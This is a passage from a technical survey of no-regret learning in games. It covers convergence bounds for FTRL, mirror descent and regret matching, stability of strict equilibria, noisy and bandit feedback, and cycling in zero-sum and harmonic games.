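In both constructions, a long chain of small gains causes the delay. Each gain raises the potential, which limits how long the chain can be. Anagnostides and colleagues use this to prove an upper bound on convergence time for any no-regret rule, provided that the players take turns and are lazy. A lazy player adopts the strategy that the rule recommends only if it would earn at least epsilon more than the current one under current payoffs.

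Every adopted change raises the potential by at least epsilon, so the number of changes is at most the range of the potential divided by epsilon. We must also bound the wait between changes. While nobody changes, payoffs are constant. If the profile is not a 2·epsilon-equilibrium, some player could gain more than 2·epsilon by switching to some action, while the recommendations they reject would gain them less than epsilon. Each round therefore adds more than epsilon to the regret of the recommended strategies. Payoffs from before the last change can offset this, but only in proportion to the number of rounds played by then. Since the rule has no regret, the wait must end, and the time of the next change is at most 1 + P/epsilon times the time of the last one, for some constant P that depends on the game.

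Multiplying these factors gives a bound of exp(O(1/epsilon²)) rounds, or more tightly exp(O((1/epsilon) log(1/epsilon))). The tighter bound has the same form as the lower bounds, since a chain of s steps, each worth 1/s of the range, takes about s! rounds, and s! grows like exp(s log s). The bound is too large to serve as an estimate. With a potential of range 1, P = 2 and epsilon = 0.1, it is 21^10, or about 17 trillion rounds. It does guarantee that play reaches an approximate equilibrium, even under no-regret rules that could otherwise miss equilibrium forever. It does not cover ordinary FTRL, where every player updates in every round.

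### Rules that forget

Mirror descent, which chooses the next strategy by weighing current payoffs against the distance from the current strategy, can be much faster. *On Last-Iterate Convergence Beyond Zero-Sum Games* (2022) proves that in a potential game it reaches an epsilon-equilibrium within O(1/epsilon²) rounds if the penalty is smooth, meaning that its slope changes at a bounded rate. The guarantee covers only the best iterate, but players can stop once they reach the tolerance.

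With the Euclidean penalty, mirror descent is projected gradient ascent, and the proof is short. Each new strategy is the closest mixed strategy to x_i + eta · v_i. The geometry of projection implies that a player's gain from deviating is at most

(√2/eta + ‖v_i‖) · ‖x_i^(t+1) − x_i^t‖

For this algorithm, the gap must be small in any round where the strategy barely moves. With a small enough learning rate, the total squared movement is bounded, so in at least one of T rounds the movement is at most of order 1/√T, and so is the gap. FTRL's total squared movement is also bounded, but FTRL can almost stop moving while its gap is large, as it does at the spurious fixed points described earlier, so this argument does not bound its gap.

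In the spiral with G = 100 and eta = 0.05, projected gradient ascent also jumps to the cell worth 3 after one round. It then moves probability eta/2 per round towards the better action, so each of the six switches takes at most about 40 rounds, and the whole path to the equilibrium takes at most about 240. FTRL with the same penalty and learning rate takes about 770,000 rounds.

Switching from FTRL to mirror descent does not by itself avoid the exponential lower bound, because MWU with a constant learning rate belongs to both families. MWU stores its memory of past payoffs in the tiny probabilities of actions that have fallen behind. Its entropy penalty is steep, and therefore not smooth. *Fast Rates in α-Potential Games via Regularized Mirror Descent* (2026) proves a rate of order 1/√T for a version of mirror descent with an added penalty, assuming that every action always keeps some minimum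 probability. The bound is inversely proportional to that minimum, so it would be useless if probabilities could shrink exponentially.

Smooth mirror descent also has a stronger guarantee in games that are only near a potential game. The 2022 paper shows that if a game is at distance δ from a potential game, the potential of that nearby game keeps rising until the gap is of order √δ. The corresponding argument for the replicator dynamics in the last section could not rule out long stays near profiles with a large gap.

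In their paper on constrained optimization, Anagnostides and colleagues note that FTRL's slowness to bring back an unused option can be an advantage because it keeps solutions sparse. Engineers have used this sparsity in predicting ad clicks.

### Regret matching

Regret matching plays each action with probability proportional to its regret so far, and gives zero probability to actions whose regret is negative. It has no learning rate to tune, and its variants have been central to programs that play poker. Anagnostides, Tewolde and colleagues (2025), in *Convergence of Regret Matching in Potential Games and Constrained Optimization*, show that it has the same weakness as FTRL. On a version of the spiral with m actions, it needs m^(Ω(m)) rounds to reach a gap of order one over a power of m, even when players start from a uniform mix and whether or not they take turns. If an action has a regret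 of −R and now earns 1 more per round than the current one, the player takes about R rounds to try it.

Regret matching plus avoids this problem by resetting every negative regret to zero after each round, so no action can build up a deficit. If lazy players take turns, it reaches an epsilon-equilibrium within 1 + (mρ)²/epsilon⁴ rounds, where ρ is the range of the potential. Each update raises the potential by at least the player's squared gap divided by their total regret. Total regret grows at most like √t, so over T rounds these increases sum to at least order epsilon² · √T, and the sum cannot exceed ρ. If regret grew in proportion to t, the sum would grow only like log T, and the same argument would give an exponential bound.

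If players also discount old regrets, multiplying them by 1 − γ in every round, the bound falls to 1 + mρ/(epsilon² √γ). For ten actions, a potential of range 1 and epsilon = 0.01, the first bound is 10 billion rounds and the second, with γ = 0.25, is 200,000.

### How much the lower bounds should worry a user

All the lower bounds describe worst-case games, and none of these papers shows how common those games are. The spiral needs a long chain of small gains with no shortcuts, and play has to enter it at the outer end. Most potential games may contain no such spiral. But play can still converge slowly in a small game, as the five-action example shows, or with a small learning rate.

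A run that is heading for a long plateau usually gives some warning.

- The potential rises in steps, and each flat stretch lasts several times longer than the one before. In the four-action run, the ratios between successive stays were 2, 3.5, 3.9, 5.0 and 6.0.
- The gap sits at a steady level while the strategies are nearly pure. On the spiral only one player can gain at a time.
- The deficits of unused actions grow in proportion to the number of rounds played. The L/d estimate from the checking routine therefore predicts the length of the current plateau from its first round.
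- Average regret is close to zero but the gap is not.
- The gap dips briefly when a player switches, then returns to its old level. With fictitious play, the gap of average play behaves differently. It shrinks during a stay and grows after a switch. In the four-action run, it was about 0.19 just before the last switch and about 0.36 five hundred rounds later.

If these signs appear, the simplest test is to run projected gradient ascent from a copy of the current strategies with a small learning rate. If the potential soon rises well above the plateau, old scores were keeping FTRL at a profile that is not an equilibrium.

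## Checking whether a strict equilibrium attracts play

In the spiral games of the last section, play ends at a strict equilibrium, where each player has exactly one best response, and it settles there quickly once it gets close. The same happens at any strict equilibrium of a finite game, with or without a potential, and FTRL converges to it from every start that is close enough. In almost all games, only strict equilibria attract all nearby play.

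### The energy

Without a potential, the proof needs another Lyapunov function, and the natural choice is a distance to the equilibrium. Fix a profile p and write z_i = eta · y_i for player i's scaled scores. FTRL picks the strategy that maximises Σ_a z_i(a) q(a) − h(q), and h*(z_i) is the value of that maximum. The energy of player i is the amount by which p_i falls short of it:

F_i = h*(z_i) − [Σ_a z_i(a) p_i(a) − h(p_i)]

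The energy is never negative, and it is zero only when FTRL is currently playing p_i. With the entropy penalty, it equals the Kullback-Leibler divergence, Σ_a p_i(a) log(p_i(a)/x_i(a)). If p_i puts probability 1 on a single action a*, the energy is −log x_i(a*).

Mertikopoulos and Sandholm (2014) introduced the energy as the Fenchel coupling in *Learning in games via reinforcement and regularization*, because strategies alone do not determine later play when the penalty is non-steep. Suppose a player with the Euclidean penalty plays B with certainty. The distance from this strategy to A is the same whether B leads A by 1 or by 100 in scaled score, but the energy relative to A equals that lead.

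In continuous time, with eta = 1, the slope of h* is the current strategy, so

dF_i/dt = Σ_a v_i(a; x) [x_i(a) − p_i(a)] = u_i(x) − u_i(p_i, x_−i)

Let E be the sum of the players' energies. E falls at a rate equal to the sum of the gains each player would make by switching alone from x_i to p_i.

Now let p be a strict equilibrium. At p, every other action earns strictly less than the equilibrium action a*_i. Payoffs are continuous, so there is a neighbourhood of p in which every other action still earns less by at least some c > 0. Inside it,

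dE/dt ≤ −c Σ_i [1 − x_i(a*_i)]

The right side is negative everywhere except at p. Play that starts with small enough energy stays in the neighbourhood, because its energy would have to increase for it to leave, and it converges to p.

### The argument on the coordination game

Take the equilibrium (A, A) of the game with payoffs 2 and 1, and let x and y be the probabilities with which the players choose A. Under the replicator dynamics the energy is −log(xy), and it falls at the rate

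(1 − x)(3y − 1) + (1 − y)(3x − 1) = 4(x + y) − 6xy − 2

Since x + y is at least 2√(xy), this rate is positive whenever xy is between 1/9 and 1. So if play starts with xy > 1/9, the energy keeps falling and play converges to (A, A). If we draw the starting strategies uniformly at random, 64% of starts satisfy this condition, while 74% lead to (A, A). The same calculation for (B, B) gives the condition (1 − x)(1 − y) > 4/9, which 20% of starts satisfy, while 26% lead to (B, B).

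The condition depends only on the payoffs near one equilibrium, so it can be used in games where nobody can write down the exact boundary. It is usually more conservative than it was here.

Unlike the potential argument, convergence of discrete play near a strict equilibrium doesn't require a small learning rate. Since p_i plays only a*_i, its energy depends only on the leads of a*_i over the other actions, and it never rises when these leads grow. Every round spent in the neighbourhood adds at least eta · c to each scaled lead, and larger leads bring play closer to p. In the game with two identical roads, for example, players with eta = 10 cycle if they start alike, but they still settle on different roads if they start close to them.

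### How fast play arrives

The leads also determine the speed. Giannou, Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis and Mertikopoulos, in *The convergence rate of regularized learning in games*, consider penalties of the form h(q) = Σ_a θ(q(a)). For such a penalty, the slope θ′ at the probability of a* exceeds the slope at the probability of any other action in use by exactly the scaled lead. Solving for the other action's probability gives an upper bound in terms of the lead ℓ:

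- e^(−ℓ) for the entropy,
- max(0, 1 − ℓ) for the Euclidean penalty,
- 4/(2 + ℓ)² for the penalty −4 Σ_a √q(a), which some bandit algorithms use.

Near a strict equilibrium, the lead grows at least in proportion to the sum of the step sizes. With a constant step size, play approaches the equilibrium exponentially fast under MWU and reaches it in finitely many rounds under the Euclidean rule.

In this literature, the learner multiplies each round's payoffs by a step size γ_t before adding them to the scores, so a shrinking step size makes later payoffs count for less. Suppose one player has two actions, starts from an even mix, and always earns 1 more from the first action than from the second. The table gives the number of updates the player needs to reach a gap of at most 0.001.

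| Penalty | γ_t = 0.5 | γ_t = 0.5/√t | γ_t = 0.5/t |
|---|---|---|---|
| Euclidean | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Entropy | 14 | 58 | 560,000 |
| −4 Σ √q | 123 | 3,841 | more than 10^52 |

If the decreasing learning rate instead multiplies the whole payoff history, as in the regret bounds, MWU with rate 0.5/√t needs 191 updates. With rate 0.5/t it never reaches the target, because the cumulative payoff lead times the rate stays at 0.5.

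The entropy penalty has the better regret bound when there are many actions, but it converges more slowly here than the other standard rule. Giannou and colleagues conclude that advice on tuning for low regret does not apply to convergence. Their convergence rates hold only once play is near the equilibrium, so they don't contradict the exponential lower bounds. In the four-action spiral, nearly all of the 770,500 rounds pass before play gets near the cell worth 9.

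### Momentum

Lotidis, Giannou and colleagues (2024), in *Accelerated regularized learning in finite N-person games*, speed up the final approach by summing payoffs twice. Each player keeps a running total of payoffs, called momentum, and adds that total to the scores in every round. If a strategy has a steady payoff advantage, its lead in score then grows with the square of time, so under the entropy penalty the distance to a strict equilibrium shrinks like e^(−cT²) instead of e^(−cT). In the one-player example with a step of 0.5, momentum cuts the updates needed to reach a gap of 0.001 from 14 to 7, and a gap of one in a billion from 42 to 13.

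The idea comes from Nesterov's accelerated gradient method, which also applies friction to the momentum. Lotidis and colleagues show that friction only slows convergence here. With Nesterov's friction value, the exponent in the convergence rate is a quarter of what it is without friction. The speedup from momentum also holds when payoffs are noisy.

Momentum also makes an old lead slower to erase. Suppose one action earns 1 more per round than another for 100 rounds, then 1 less. Plain FTRL erases the first action's lead in another 100 rounds. With momentum, the lead keeps growing for 100 rounds after the change and disappears only after about 241. When play spirals, each switch requires an old lead to disappear, so momentum would probably lengthen the time between switches.

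### Why only strict equilibria attract

A profile is stable if play that starts close enough to it stays as close as we like. It is attracting if play that starts close enough converges to it. Strict equilibria have both properties. Conversely, Flokas and colleagues proved that under FTRL in continuous time, any Nash equilibrium with both properties is strict.

Their proof starts from the fact that, in every game and for every penalty, the speed at which a score grows does not depend on that score. This is because the payoff v_i(a; x) depends on what the other players do and not on player i's own strategy. By Liouville's formula, the flow of scores therefore preserves volume, so a block of starting scores may change shape but its total volume stays the same.

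A fully mixed equilibrium cannot be both stable and attracting, because the learning dynamics preserve volume in the space of score differences. Strategies depend only on differences between a player's scores, so we can measure each score relative to that of the player's last action. A small block of strategies around the equilibrium corresponds to a bounded block of score differences with positive volume. If the equilibrium were stable and attracting, the dynamics would eventually squeeze the whole block into an arbitrarily small region around one point, and its volume would have to shrink.

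At the mixed equilibrium of the coordination game, the eigenvalues are 2/3 and −2/3, so deviations grow in one direction at the same rate as they shrink in the other, which preserves volume. Volume preservation also makes play return near its starting point in the games of the next section.

The argument does not rule out convergence to a strict equilibrium, because the scores need not converge to a point. Near (A, A), they go to infinity while the strategies converge. Under MWU, a small region of log-odds keeps its area, but the corresponding region of strategies has approximately that area times x(1 − x)y(1 − y), where x and y are the players' probabilities of choosing A. When both probabilities are 0.99, this factor is about 640 times smaller than when both players mix evenly.

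When players use only some of their actions at equilibrium, Flokas and colleagues reduce the problem to the smaller game with only those actions. With a steep penalty, the replicator equation and its relatives are also defined on the face of the strategy space that corresponds to this smaller game. The equilibrium is fully mixed there, so the volume argument applies. With a non-steep penalty, play near the equilibrium drops all other actions in finite time and then follows the dynamics of the smaller game. This step assumes that every best response has positive probability at equilibrium, which holds in almost all games.

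### What instability leaves open

An equilibrium that fails this test can still be the limit of play from particular starting points. In the coordination game, play that starts anywhere on the curve x + y + √(xy) = 1 converges to the mixed equilibrium. Such an equilibrium can also be stable without attracting play. In Matching Pennies, for example, continuous-time play circles the equilibrium, where both players mix evenly, without approaching it.

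With ties in the payoffs, play can converge from every start even in a game with no strict equilibrium. Suppose player 2 always earns 1 more from A than from B, while player 1 earns 1 from choosing A against B and 0 otherwise. Under the replicator dynamics, player 2's probability of B shrinks exponentially. Player 1's advantage from A equals that probability, so the total advantage over time is finite. If both players start from even mixes, player 1's odds of A double, and the probability of A converges to 2/3. The limit depends on the start, but it is always a Nash equilibrium, since player 1 is indifferent once player 2 plays A. Each of these equilibria is stable, but none attracts all nearby starts.

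The theorem therefore rules out a mixed equilibrium as a prediction that holds under small changes in the starting point, though a particular run could still have a small equilibrium gap.

### When players see noisy payoffs

So far, every player has known the expected payoff of each action against the others' mixed strategies. In practice, a player may see only what each action would have earned against the actions the others drew. This signal is correct on average, but a run of unlucky draws can push play away from the equilibrium, perhaps permanently, so no convergence guarantee can hold with certainty.

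Under noisy play, an equilibrium counts as attracting if, for any probability below one, play that starts close enough to it stays close and converges to it with at least that probability. In *Survival of the strictest*, Giannou, Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis and Mertikopoulos (2021) prove that strict equilibria meet this standard in discrete time for every penalty of the separable form above. *Exponentially fast convergence to (strict) equilibrium via hedging* (2016) showed earlier that MWU converges locally to strict equilibria at an exponential rate, whatever the size of the noise.

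In the coordination game, the chance that a player loses an early lead for A depends on the learning rate. Suppose both players use MWU and start at probability 0.9 on A, and each sees the payoff difference between A and B with Gaussian noise of standard deviation 2. While both stay above 0.5, A is better by at least 0.5 per round on average. A standard random-walk bound then limits the probability that a given player's lead ever disappears to exp(−L/4), where L is the starting lead in unscaled scores, or 2.2/eta. Summing this bound over the two players shows that the chance of either losing the lead is at most 67% for eta = 0.5, 0.8% for eta = 0.1 and 0.003% for eta = 0.05. The bound is smaller at lower rates because each noisy payoff moves the probabilities less, so the noise averages out over more rounds.

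Mixed equilibria are less stable with noise than without it. In Matching Pennies, a player at the even mix who sees the opponent's coin learns that one action would have won 1 and the other lost 1. With eta = 0.5, that single signal moves the player's probability of choosing the winning action from 0.50 to 0.73. Giannou and colleagues prove instability by showing that, at a mixed equilibrium, some player almost always has two actions in use whose signals differ by a fixed amount with positive probability. Play therefore can't be confined to an arbitrarily small neighbourhood of the equilibrium, whatever the step size.

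Lotidis, Mertikopoulos and colleagues (2025), in *Robust equilibria in continuous games*, show that if the noise never fades, FTRL with a constant step converges to a fully mixed equilibrium with probability zero from any start. With such noise, the special starts in the coordination game therefore no longer lead to the mixed equilibrium. In continuous time, *The impact of uncertainty on regularized learning in games* proves that with a steep penalty and persistent noise, every player comes arbitrarily close to some pure strategy within a finite time, and that the only possible limits are pure Nash equilibria. The gap can still converge when the strategies do not. In the example with ties, noise makes player 1 wander between A and B forever, but the gap goes to zero because player 2's probability of B does.

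Noise also reverses part of the earlier comparison with projected gradient ascent. Suppose the correct direction is +1 but the signal is 3 or −1 with equal probability. A player using projected gradient ascent who has reached the equilibrium steps off it half the time, forever. Under Euclidean FTRL, the lead keeps growing on average, so a single signal of −1 eventually makes no difference. This trade-off doesn't arise with a steep penalty and a constant step, because the two methods then coincide.

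### When players see only their own payoff

With payoff-only (bandit) feedback, a player sees only the payoff of the action it chose. The usual remedy is importance weighting, which estimates the chosen action's payoff as the observed payoff divided by the probability of choosing that action, and every other action's payoff as zero. For example, an action with payoff 1 and probability 0.01 gets an estimate of 100 about once every hundred rounds and 0 otherwise, so the estimate averages 1.

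Such estimates vary more as probabilities shrink. Players therefore choose uniformly at random with probability κ_t in round t and follow their strategy otherwise. This exploration limits the average squared size of an estimate to order 1/κ_t but introduces a bias of order κ_t.

The proof in *Survival of the strictest* follows the energy over many rounds. The pull of the equilibrium lowers it in every round that play spends nearby, and three kinds of error can raise it:

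1. The bias adds at most a constant times Σ_t γ_t κ_t.
2. The random errors average to zero, but their sum fluctuates by an amount of order √(Σ_t γ_t²/κ_t).
3. Moving in discrete steps adds a constant times the sum of γ_t² times the squared estimates, which is also of order Σ_t γ_t²/κ_t.

Play starts with at most a quarter of the energy at which it could leave the neighbourhood, and each of the two errors may add at most another quarter. The argument works if both error sums are finite and the steps are small enough. The steps must also have an infinite sum, or play could stall before it reaches the equilibrium. For γ_t proportional to t^(−p) and κ_t proportional to t^(−q), the conditions are p + q > 1 and 2p − q > 1, with p at most 1. Together they require p > 2/3, so MWU converges no faster than about exp(−c · t^(1/3)).

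In their paper on rates, Giannou and colleagues show that these conditions are sufficient but not necessary near a strict equilibrium. They track the leads instead of the energy, so the accumulated errors may grow without limit as long as they grow more slowly than the lead. With a constant step, the lead grows in proportion to t, while the accumulated random errors in the payoffs grow only like √t. Payoff-only feedback makes the errors larger, but the lead still outgrows them if κ_t shrinks like t^(−r) with r between 0 and 1/2. The convergence rates are the same as with full information, up to constants.

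These rates describe the strategy before exploration is added. Actual play stays about κ_t away from the equilibrium, and κ_t shrinks slowly. In the one-player example with κ_t = t^(−0.4), exploration alone keeps the gap above 0.001 for about 5.6 million rounds, although the strategy without exploration could reach that gap in a few dozen. A player who wants a small gap sooner has to stop exploring at some point.

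These theorems all assume that play starts near one equilibrium. For potential games, Amélie Heliou, Johanne Cohen and Panayotis Mertikopoulos showed in 2017 that EXP3, the payoff-only form of MWU, converges when players explore explicitly. It converges more slowly than exponentially. Giannou and colleagues get a faster local rate because they allow larger steps.

### Sets of actions that attract play

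A game without a strict equilibrium may still have a smaller set of actions that play enters and never leaves. Given a subset of actions for each player, a face is the set of profiles that use only these actions. The face is closed under better replies if, against any profile in it, a player who switches to an action outside it earns strictly less than before. It is enough to check that every action inside earns strictly more than every action outside against each pure combination of the others' inside actions. If each subset contains one action, the condition defines a strict equilibrium.

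In *The Equivalence of Dynamic and Strategic Stability under Regularized Learning in Games*, Boone and Mertikopoulos prove that under noisy FTRL with a steep penalty, a face is stable and attracting exactly when it is closed under better replies. The result covers payoff-only feedback and constant steps. The convergence rates are the same as for strict equilibria, so MWU approaches the face exponentially fast. The Euclidean rule reaches a closed face in finitely many rounds.

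Consider Matching Pennies with a third action, Pass. A player who passes earns 3 if the other also passes and −2 otherwise. A player who plays heads or tails against Pass earns 0. Both players passing is a strict equilibrium. The face with only heads and tails is also closed, because against heads or tails, Pass earns −2 and the other two actions earn at least −1. If both players start with a probability of Pass below 1/4, Pass earns less than either heads or tails and its probability goes to zero. If both start above 1/2, Pass earns more than either and play converges to the strict equilibrium.

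You can find a closed face by hand by starting from any pure profile and adding each outside action that does at least as well as some inside action against some combination of the others' inside actions, until there is nothing left to add. Every game has at least one minimal closed face, meaning one that contains no smaller closed face. Such a face always contains a Nash equilibrium, but it can also contain strictly dominated actions. Suppose player 1 in Matching Pennies has a third action that always earns −0.5. Mixing heads and tails evenly always earns 0, so the third action is strictly dominated and FTRL drives its probability to zero. But the third action does better than heads or tails when they lose and earn −1, so the only closed face is the whole game. The whole game is also the only closed face in the earlier example where three players in a circle each want to differ from the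 next. The theorem gives no information about such games.

When play is near a closed face, the probabilities of actions outside it go to zero, but the gap need not become small. In the game with Pass, players who start with little weight on Pass end up playing ordinary Matching Pennies, where current play does not converge.

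## Recognising games in which play cycles: zero-sum and harmonic games

Near a strict equilibrium, the energy falls until play reaches the equilibrium. In Matching Pennies and many similar games, the energy stays constant in continuous time, so current play circles the equilibrium. In discrete time the energy rises, so current play spirals away from the equilibrium.

### Constant energy in zero-sum games

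Take a two-player zero-sum game with an interior equilibrium p, meaning one in which both players use every action. The last section showed that the energy relative to p changes at the rate

dE/dt = Σ_i [u_i(x) − u_i(p_i, x_−i)]

The payoffs u_1(x) and u_2(x) cancel, which leaves −u_1(p_1, x_2) − u_2(x_1, p_2). Since p uses every action, each player is indifferent among all actions when the opponent plays p, so both players earn their equilibrium payoffs at (p_1, x_2) and (x_1, p_2). The remaining terms are minus the equilibrium payoffs of players 1 and 2, which also cancel, so dE/dt = 0.

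In Matching Pennies, let x be the matcher's probability of heads and y the other player's. With the entropy penalty, the energy relative to the even mix is

E = −½ log(4x(1 − x)) − ½ log(4y(1 − y))

so the product x(1 − x)y(1 − y) never changes. From (0.6, 0.5), both probabilities swing between 0.4 and 0.6 forever. One circuit takes about 6.3 units of time, and the equilibrium gap moves between about 0.14 and 0.20 without shrinking.

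Play can cycle forever and still remain an epsilon-equilibrium. *When and Why is Optimistic Multiplicative Weights Slow?* (Lazarsfeld, Barakat and colleagues, 2026) gives an inequality which implies that the gap in a two-player zero-sum game is at most 2A√E, where A is the largest payoff in absolute value and E is the entropy energy relative to an interior equilibrium. In continuous time E is constant, so play that starts with E ≤ (epsilon/2A)² remains an epsilon-equilibrium.

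### Recurrence

In larger games, the path need not form a closed loop. Mertikopoulos, Papadimitriou and Piliouras (2017) proved in *Cycles in Adversarial Regularized Learning* that in every two-player zero-sum game with an interior equilibrium, continuous-time FTRL returns arbitrarily close to its starting point infinitely often, for almost every starting point. This property is called Poincaré recurrence.

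The proof uses two facts about the differences between a player's scores. Their flow preserves volume, as the last section explained. They also stay bounded, because the equilibrium gives every action positive probability, so the energy would grow without limit if any action's score fell behind another's without limit.

A theorem that Henri Poincaré published in 1890 implies that almost every path returns arbitrarily close to its starting point. The images of a small patch of starting points at times 1, 2, 3 and so on all have the same volume and lie in one bounded region, so two of them must overlap. Running the flow backwards from the overlap shows that a later image overlaps the original patch, so some points in the patch return to it. This works for patches of any size, so the returns can be arbitrarily close. A path that returns like this cannot converge unless it never moves.

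The calculation of dE/dt relies only on the choice map being the slope of h*, so the players may use different regularisers. For example, if the matcher uses MWU and the opponent uses the Euclidean rule, the constant quantity is −½ log(4x(1 − x)) + (y − ½)² while the opponent plays both actions with positive probability. With a non-steep regulariser, the path has kinks where an action's probability reaches or leaves zero, but recurrence still holds.

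Mertikopoulos and colleagues extend the theorem to networks of two-player zero-sum games with an interior equilibrium, where the sum of all players' energies is constant. The terms cancel as before because a neighbour loses whatever a player's equilibrium strategy earns from it, and the equilibrium leaves every player indifferent among their actions. Rescaling one player's payoffs by a positive factor changes the path of play, but play is still recurrent.

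### Equilibria that leave actions out

Many zero-sum games have no interior equilibrium. Some equilibrium p then uses every action that any equilibrium uses, and each remaining action a earns less against p than the equilibrium payoff, by some amount d_i(a) > 0. The same calculation gives

dE/dt = −Σ_i Σ_a x_i(a) d_i(a), summed over the actions that p leaves out

The energy now falls as long as players put weight on actions that p does not use. Mertikopoulos and colleagues prove that play converges to the face of the strategy space that contains only the actions used by p. There the energy stops falling, and play keeps moving as it would in a game with an interior equilibrium.

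If the only equilibrium is pure, this face is a single point and play converges to it. If player 1 in Matching Pennies has a third action that always loses 0.5 to the opponent, the energy falls at a rate equal to half the probability of that action. Play then approaches ordinary Matching Pennies and typically keeps cycling there. Predicting whether play cycles in a zero-sum game therefore requires checking which actions its equilibria use.

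### Harmonic games

Harmonic games extend this pattern to many players and to payoffs that do not cancel. Recall that the balance condition gives positive weights m_i and a fully mixed equilibrium q with, at every profile x,

Σ_i m_i [u_i(x) − u_i(q_i, x_−i)] = 0

The left side is the rate of change of the weighted energy Σ_i m_i F_i, where F_i is player i's energy relative to q_i. Legacci, Mertikopoulos and colleagues (2024), in *No-regret learning in harmonic games*, show that this weighted energy is constant in every harmonic game, and that no other games have a constant of this form. Since the flow of score differences preserves volume in every game, continuous-time FTRL is recurrent in all harmonic games. Legacci and colleagues had earlier proved this for MWU with equal weights and conjectured that recurrence extends to the rest of FTRL.

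One example is a game in which an army chooses whether to attack a fortress, and the fortress chooses whether to defend itself.

| | Fortress defends | Fortress does not defend |
|---|---|---|
| **Army attacks** | −3, 1 | 2, −4 |
| **Army stays away** | 0, −1 | 0, 0 |

The payoffs add up to −2, −2, −1 and 0, so this isn't a zero-sum game. It is harmonic with weights 6 for the army and 5 for the fortress. In equilibrium the army attacks with probability 1/6 and the fortress defends with probability 2/5. If x and y are the current probabilities of attack and defence, MWU in continuous time keeps x(1 − x)⁵y²(1 − y)³ constant. The unweighted sum of the two energies rises and falls during each circuit, so a plot of the energy to test for cycling needs the right weights. If the players have different learning rates, the weight on player i's energy is m_i/eta_i instead of m_i.

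Energy also stays constant only when payoffs are exact. *The impact of uncertainty on regularized learning in games* proves that in any harmonic game the expected energy of continuous-time FTRL goes to infinity under any persistent noise, however small.

### One step outwards

Where the flow runs along a closed curve around the equilibrium, a straight step of discrete FTRL lands outside the curve.

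Suppose the matcher and the opponent in Matching Pennies both use MWU with eta = 0.1 and initially play heads with probabilities 0.6 and 0.5. Because the opponent plays heads half the time, the matcher's expected payoff is 0 from either action, and the matcher stays at 0.6. The opponent's expected payoff is −0.2 from heads and 0.2 from tails, so the opponent's log-odds of heads fall by 0.1 × 0.4 = 0.04, and their probability of heads falls from 0.5 to about 0.490. The energy rises from 0.0204 to 0.0206.

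An identity in the paper by Legacci and colleagues explains the increase. When a player's scores change, their energy changes by the sum of two terms. The first cancels across players because of the balance condition. The second is the distance from the old strategy to the new scores. With the entropy penalty, this distance is the Kullback-Leibler divergence from the old strategy to the new one, which is positive whenever the strategy changes. Here it is 0 for the matcher, whose strategy did not change, and 0.0002 for the other player.

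For small eta, the distance is about eta²/2 times the variance of the player's payoffs across the actions in their mixed strategy. The same variance drives the potential up in a potential game and drives play away from the equilibrium in a harmonic game.

Near the centre of Matching Pennies, the energy grows by a factor of 1 + eta² per round. A circuit takes about 2π/eta rounds, so the energy grows by a factor of about 1.87 per circuit at eta = 0.1 and about 1.06 at eta = 0.01. A smaller learning rate slows the spiral but doesn't stop it. The table continues the run from (0.6, 0.5) with eta = 0.1. Its figures are approximate and average the rise in energy over each circuit.

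| Highest probability of heads in a circuit | Rounds until play gets there | Rounds per circuit | Smallest gap in the circuit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0 | 63 | 0.14 |
| 0.9 | 390 | 80 | 0.54 |
| 0.99 | 740 | 121 | 0.65 |
| 0.999 | 1,160 | 166 | 0.67 |

The gap is smallest in the first circuit and grows after that, so more rounds improve neither the last iterate nor the best iterate.

Euclidean FTRL spirals in the same way but reaches the edge of the strategy space in finite time. Legacci and colleagues analyse the case where the penalty is half the squared probability of heads, and find that the squared distance from equilibrium grows by a factor of 1 + 16 · eta² per round. With the standard Euclidean penalty, which counts both actions, the factor is 1 + 4 · eta². From (0.6, 0.5) with eta = 0.1, the 86th update takes one player to a pure strategy. After that, play cycles through best responses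 forever.

### Drift to the boundary

Bailey and Piliouras (2018) proved in *Multiplicative Weights Update in Zero-Sum Games* that MWU moves away from interior equilibria and towards the boundary in zero-sum games generally. If there is no interior equilibrium, play first approaches the smallest face that contains all the equilibria, then moves away from equilibrium within that face. Their results extend to other FTRL rules, to networks of zero-sum games, and to players with different or decreasing step sizes.

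Cheung, in *Multiplicative Weights Updates with Constant Step-Size in Graphical Constant-Sum Games*, independently proved the result for MWU with a short argument by contradiction. Suppose the energy stayed below some limit. Play would then stay in a closed region that touches neither the boundary nor any equilibrium. The sum of the players' payoff variances has a positive minimum on such a region, so the energy would rise by at least a fixed amount in every round and eventually exceed the limit. The energy therefore goes to infinity, and for any given level there is a round after which at least one probability is always below it. The proof covers any constant learning rate up to 1/4, for payoffs between −1 and 1, and any fully mixed start that is not an equilibrium.

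As play drifts to the boundary, an action's probability can fall close to zero and later recover. Cheung also shows that if a two-player zero-sum game has a unique equilibrium and it is fully mixed, then for small learning rates at least two probabilities fall below every positive level infinitely often and climb back above some fixed level infinitely often. An action that has had probability 0.0001 for a hundred rounds may therefore become more likely again.

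The drift is much faster when players see only each other's sampled actions. From (0.6, 0.5) in Matching Pennies with eta = 0.1, one round of sampled play raises the energy by 0.0098 on average, about fifty times the rise with exact payoffs. *Stochastic Multiplicative Weights Updates in Zero-Sum Games* (2021) proves that play with sampled actions also goes to the boundary in every nontrivial two-player zero-sum game.

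In their paper on harmonic games, Lazarsfeld and colleagues give a lower bound on how fast play drifts away from equilibrium in polymatrix harmonic games, where each player's payoff is a sum of two-player payoffs. The bound applies to steep penalties such as the entropy. If the learning rate eta is small enough and play does not start at an equilibrium, the distance from any interior equilibrium after t rounds is at least a constant times (1 + β · eta²)^t, where β > 0 depends on the game and the starting point. In Matching Pennies, β is close to 1 near the centre. If players count the latest payoffs twice, play instead converges at a geometric rate.

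The lower bound holds only while the energy remains below a chosen limit, and β depends on that limit. This restriction is necessary because the energy in Matching Pennies eventually grows like eta · √(2t), much more slowly than geometric growth. Near the edge, each circuit adds only about 4 · eta to the energy, however wide the circuit is, because players who are almost pure have almost no payoff variance, and wider circuits take longer. For harmonic games outside the polymatrix class, the energy still never falls under plain FTRL, but Lazarsfeld and colleagues don't prove a rate.

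### Chaos

Cheung and Piliouras (2019), in *Vortices Instead of Equilibria in MinMax Optimization*, studied a whole patch of starting scores instead of a single path. In continuous time the patch keeps its volume. Under MWU with step eta, each round multiplies the volume near a given point by 1 + C · eta², up to smaller terms, and in a two-player zero-sum game C is the variance of

u_1(a, b) − v_1(a; x) + v_2(b; x)

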